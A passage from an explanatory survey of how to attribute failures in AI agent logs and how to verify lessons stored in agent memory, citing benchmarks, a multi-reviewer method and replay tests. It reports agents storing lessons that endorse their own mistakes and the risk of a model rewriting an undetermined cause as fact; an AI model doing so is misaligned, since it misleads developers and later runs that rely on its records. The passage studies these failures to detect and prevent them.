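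The step that caused a failure is harder to find in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures that happened without deliberate interference, in logs that averaged 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights, and later checks corrected another part of the budget but not this error. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best existing method found the exact step that caused the failure 13.2% of the time. The paper's own method, which compares suspicious steps with the instructions that preceded them, found it 24.1% of the time. When two people labelled the same log independently, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable alternative answers.

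Some studies report much higher scores, but mostly on errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to pick out the faulty step from its words and characters. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that uses only the words of one turn at a time.

| Method | Planted errors located | Natural failures located |
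|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute, on two different benchmarks | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Planting an error in a run can leave traces that reveal its location. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in all but one, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained models on the labels from these runs, and the models scored almost perfectly. When they added reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

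Labels for natural failures can be predictable too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule of always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label went to the point where they gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained an action that replay could confirm as the one that made success impossible. On those 66 failures, the rule did little better than chance.

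Canale and Soulis test whether a diagnosis leads to a repair, without using labels. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The system then restores the state from just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue.

The test compared 13 models on 62 failures against a placebo, in which the system chose a step at random and replayed the agent's own action. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time with the placebo, so without this comparison the models would have received credit for many recoveries they had not caused. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, and the worst raised it by 32.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number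 of comparisons. For five of the failures, no model produced a recovery.

Even when a repair works, the failure may have had other causes. In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five, compared with none with the placebo. Both changes helped, but a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have counted one of them as wrong.

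Models are therefore more reliable for shortlisting possible causes than for picking one. On 126 natural failures in another benchmark, the classifier by Duan and colleagues ranked the labelled step first 37.5% of the time and among its top three 77.8% of the time. Checking three candidates takes much less work than checking a whole log. But all of these tests cover only causes among the agent's steps, and the backup isn't one of those steps.

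### Lessons that endorse the agent's mistake

Zhu and colleagues check lessons before storing them, using a method called Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV):

1. *Execute.* Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. *Distill.* A third model compares the four runs and writes one to three candidate lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies.
3. *Verify.* The first two models separately review each candidate against the runs and the task's rules. The system stores only lessons that both approve.

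They designed it to counter the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that recommends or excuses it. A lesson counts as a trap only if the task's rules or feedback show that the agent did something wrong and the lesson endorses the same behaviour. This excludes accurate records of failures and errors that first appear when a model writes the lesson.

By this definition, "always use small pages" isn't a trap, because the agent broke no rule by requesting a large page and the false cause first appeared in the lesson. The trap rate therefore covers only some of the ways a lesson can be wrong.

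Three people labelled the lessons without knowing which method had produced each one. The lessons came from a retailer's customer-service tasks, and every task had at least one failed run.

| How the system wrote its lessons | Lessons that were traps |
|---|---|
| The agent reflected on a single run | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, with a single run | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four runs by one model | 11% |
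| EDV | 5% |

Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons per method, so readers can't tell whether the drop from 11% to 5% could be due to chance. A method that stores many more lessons could also store more traps, even at a lower rate.

A second test shows more clearly what the reviewers contribute, because every rule chose from the same pool of candidates:

| Who had to approve a lesson | Stored lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
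|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A | 90.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer B | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
| Both | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

With both reviewers, the system lost 18% of the correct lessons, which is acceptable if wrong ones do lasting damage. The reviewers' mistakes were also close to independent. Reviewer A approved 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B 32%, so with independent mistakes both would have approved 12.8% of them (0.40 × 0.32), and 12% got through. These reviewers did much better than the judges of factual answers whose errors tended to coincide with the self-grader's, perhaps because they could check each claim against four runs and a set of rules.

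To see what a trap does once an agent reads it, Zhu and colleagues chose cases on new tasks where the system had retrieved one. They ran the agent with the lesson as it was, with the lesson removed, and with its error corrected:

| Lesson in the agent's input | Runs that repeated the mistake | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

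This is direct evidence that a bad lesson can change behaviour, because nothing else in the agent's input changed. Each figure comes from 60 runs. If those runs were independent, the 25-point gain in success from correcting the lesson would be more than chance would be likely to produce, but the 15-point gain from removing it might not be. The 10-point advantage of correction over removal could also be due to chance. Some runs may have repeated the same task, which would make all these differences less certain. The agent still made the mistake in 30% of runs without the lesson, so deleting a bad lesson doesn't always remove the tendency that produced it.

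### Agreement isn't evidence

Two reviewers can correct each other's misreadings of a log, but they can't add information the log leaves out. Suppose EDV makes all four of its runs during the backup, and by chance the large pages fail and the small ones succeed. Both reviewers see this pattern and know that large pages often cause time-outs, but the logs don't show the backup. They would probably approve the lesson, as would a third reviewer with the same logs. A stored vote of two out of two would then make an untested cause look well established.

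Canale and Soulis ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step that the others most often chose, and again by how well its repairs worked. The rank correlation was 0.43. GPT-6 Astra ranked first for agreement, choosing the most popular step in 87% of failures, but eighth for repair. Interventions at the most popular step gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 at other steps, so a developer could use agreement to decide which cause to test first.

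EDV's review prompt puts the task's rules and the lessons retrieved from memory in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an earlier false lesson for a rule and approve a new lesson because it agrees with the old one. Keeping rules, observations and stored lessons in separate, labelled fields would reduce this risk.

Whether a model corrects a wrong claim can also depend on where the claim seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong statement either as a model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the statement more often when it seemed to come from one of these other sources, by 23 to 93 percentage points. This is a reason to have a different model review a lesson, or at least to present the lesson as someone else's work.

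### What a log cannot settle

*Unrecorded conditions.* Grouping the exports by hour shows that something happens at night, but not what. If the backup and a reporting job always start together, more logs of the same kind will never separate their effects. The developer has to record more, such as the server's scheduled jobs and load, or reschedule only one of the two jobs.

Some environments can't be replayed exactly. An agent can't unsend an email or make a customer forget a conversation. A live website may have changed by the next day, and a commercial model may answer differently even with identical settings. When exact replay is impossible, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose comparing many repeated runs, as long as replays with nothing changed produce results close enough to those of the original system. If even that isn't possible, investigators often can't determine whether the stated cause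 is correct.

*Several joint causes.* When an expired password and a full disk would each stop an export, a test of one factor at a time would clear both. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a factor's contribution over every order in which someone could make the repairs. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of success after repairing the faults in $S$. For the password, $p$, and the disk, $d$:

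$$\phi_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{p\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{p,d\}) - v(\{d\})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The disk also gets one half. Shah (2026) uses this method in *Causal Agent Replay* for steps that interact, but validates it only on synthetic examples with known causes.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one example, a coin toss decides the reward regardless of the program's last action, and the method correctly gives that action no credit. Page size would get no credit either, since changing it doesn't alter the chance of success. But the calculation requires a way to run or simulate each alternative, and a log records only what happened.

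Replaying a choice many times with and without a particular message would show whether the message influenced the choice, but not whether the model's account of its reasoning is accurate.

### What to store with a lesson

A later reader can repeat these checks only if the system keeps the evidence with the lesson. After the replays on the copied server, the record for the export lesson could look like this:

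| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A request for 1,000 records timed out |
| Stated cause | Page size |
| Scope | Always, as written |
| Recommendation | Use small pages |
| Source | Run identifier, steps 14 and 15, link to the unedited log |
| Writer | The model, its instruction and the information it received |
| Lessons the agent had read | None about page size |
| Counterexamples | 29 large-page successes and 5 small-page failures |
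| Comparison | 50% against 50% during the backup, 5% against 5% at other hours |
| Replays | 101 of 200 large and 98 of 200 small requests failed, on a copy of the server with the backup running |
| Other possible causes | Nightly backup, untested |
| Reviews | Who approved the lesson, when, and what evidence they had |
| Verdict | Event supported, "always" refuted, page size refuted, backup undetermined |
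| Check again when | The server or its schedule changes |

The link to the unedited log matters most because every other field depends on someone's choice of what to keep. Du warns that repeated summarizing loses rare details and recommends keeping the complete records outside the agent's input.

Before each export, the agent needs to read only the recommendation, the conditions under which it applies and the verdict on its cause. The other fields can stay in storage for audits. When a model rewrites or merges lessons, a program should copy the verdict and the source links unchanged, so that the model can't turn an "undetermined" cause into a fact.
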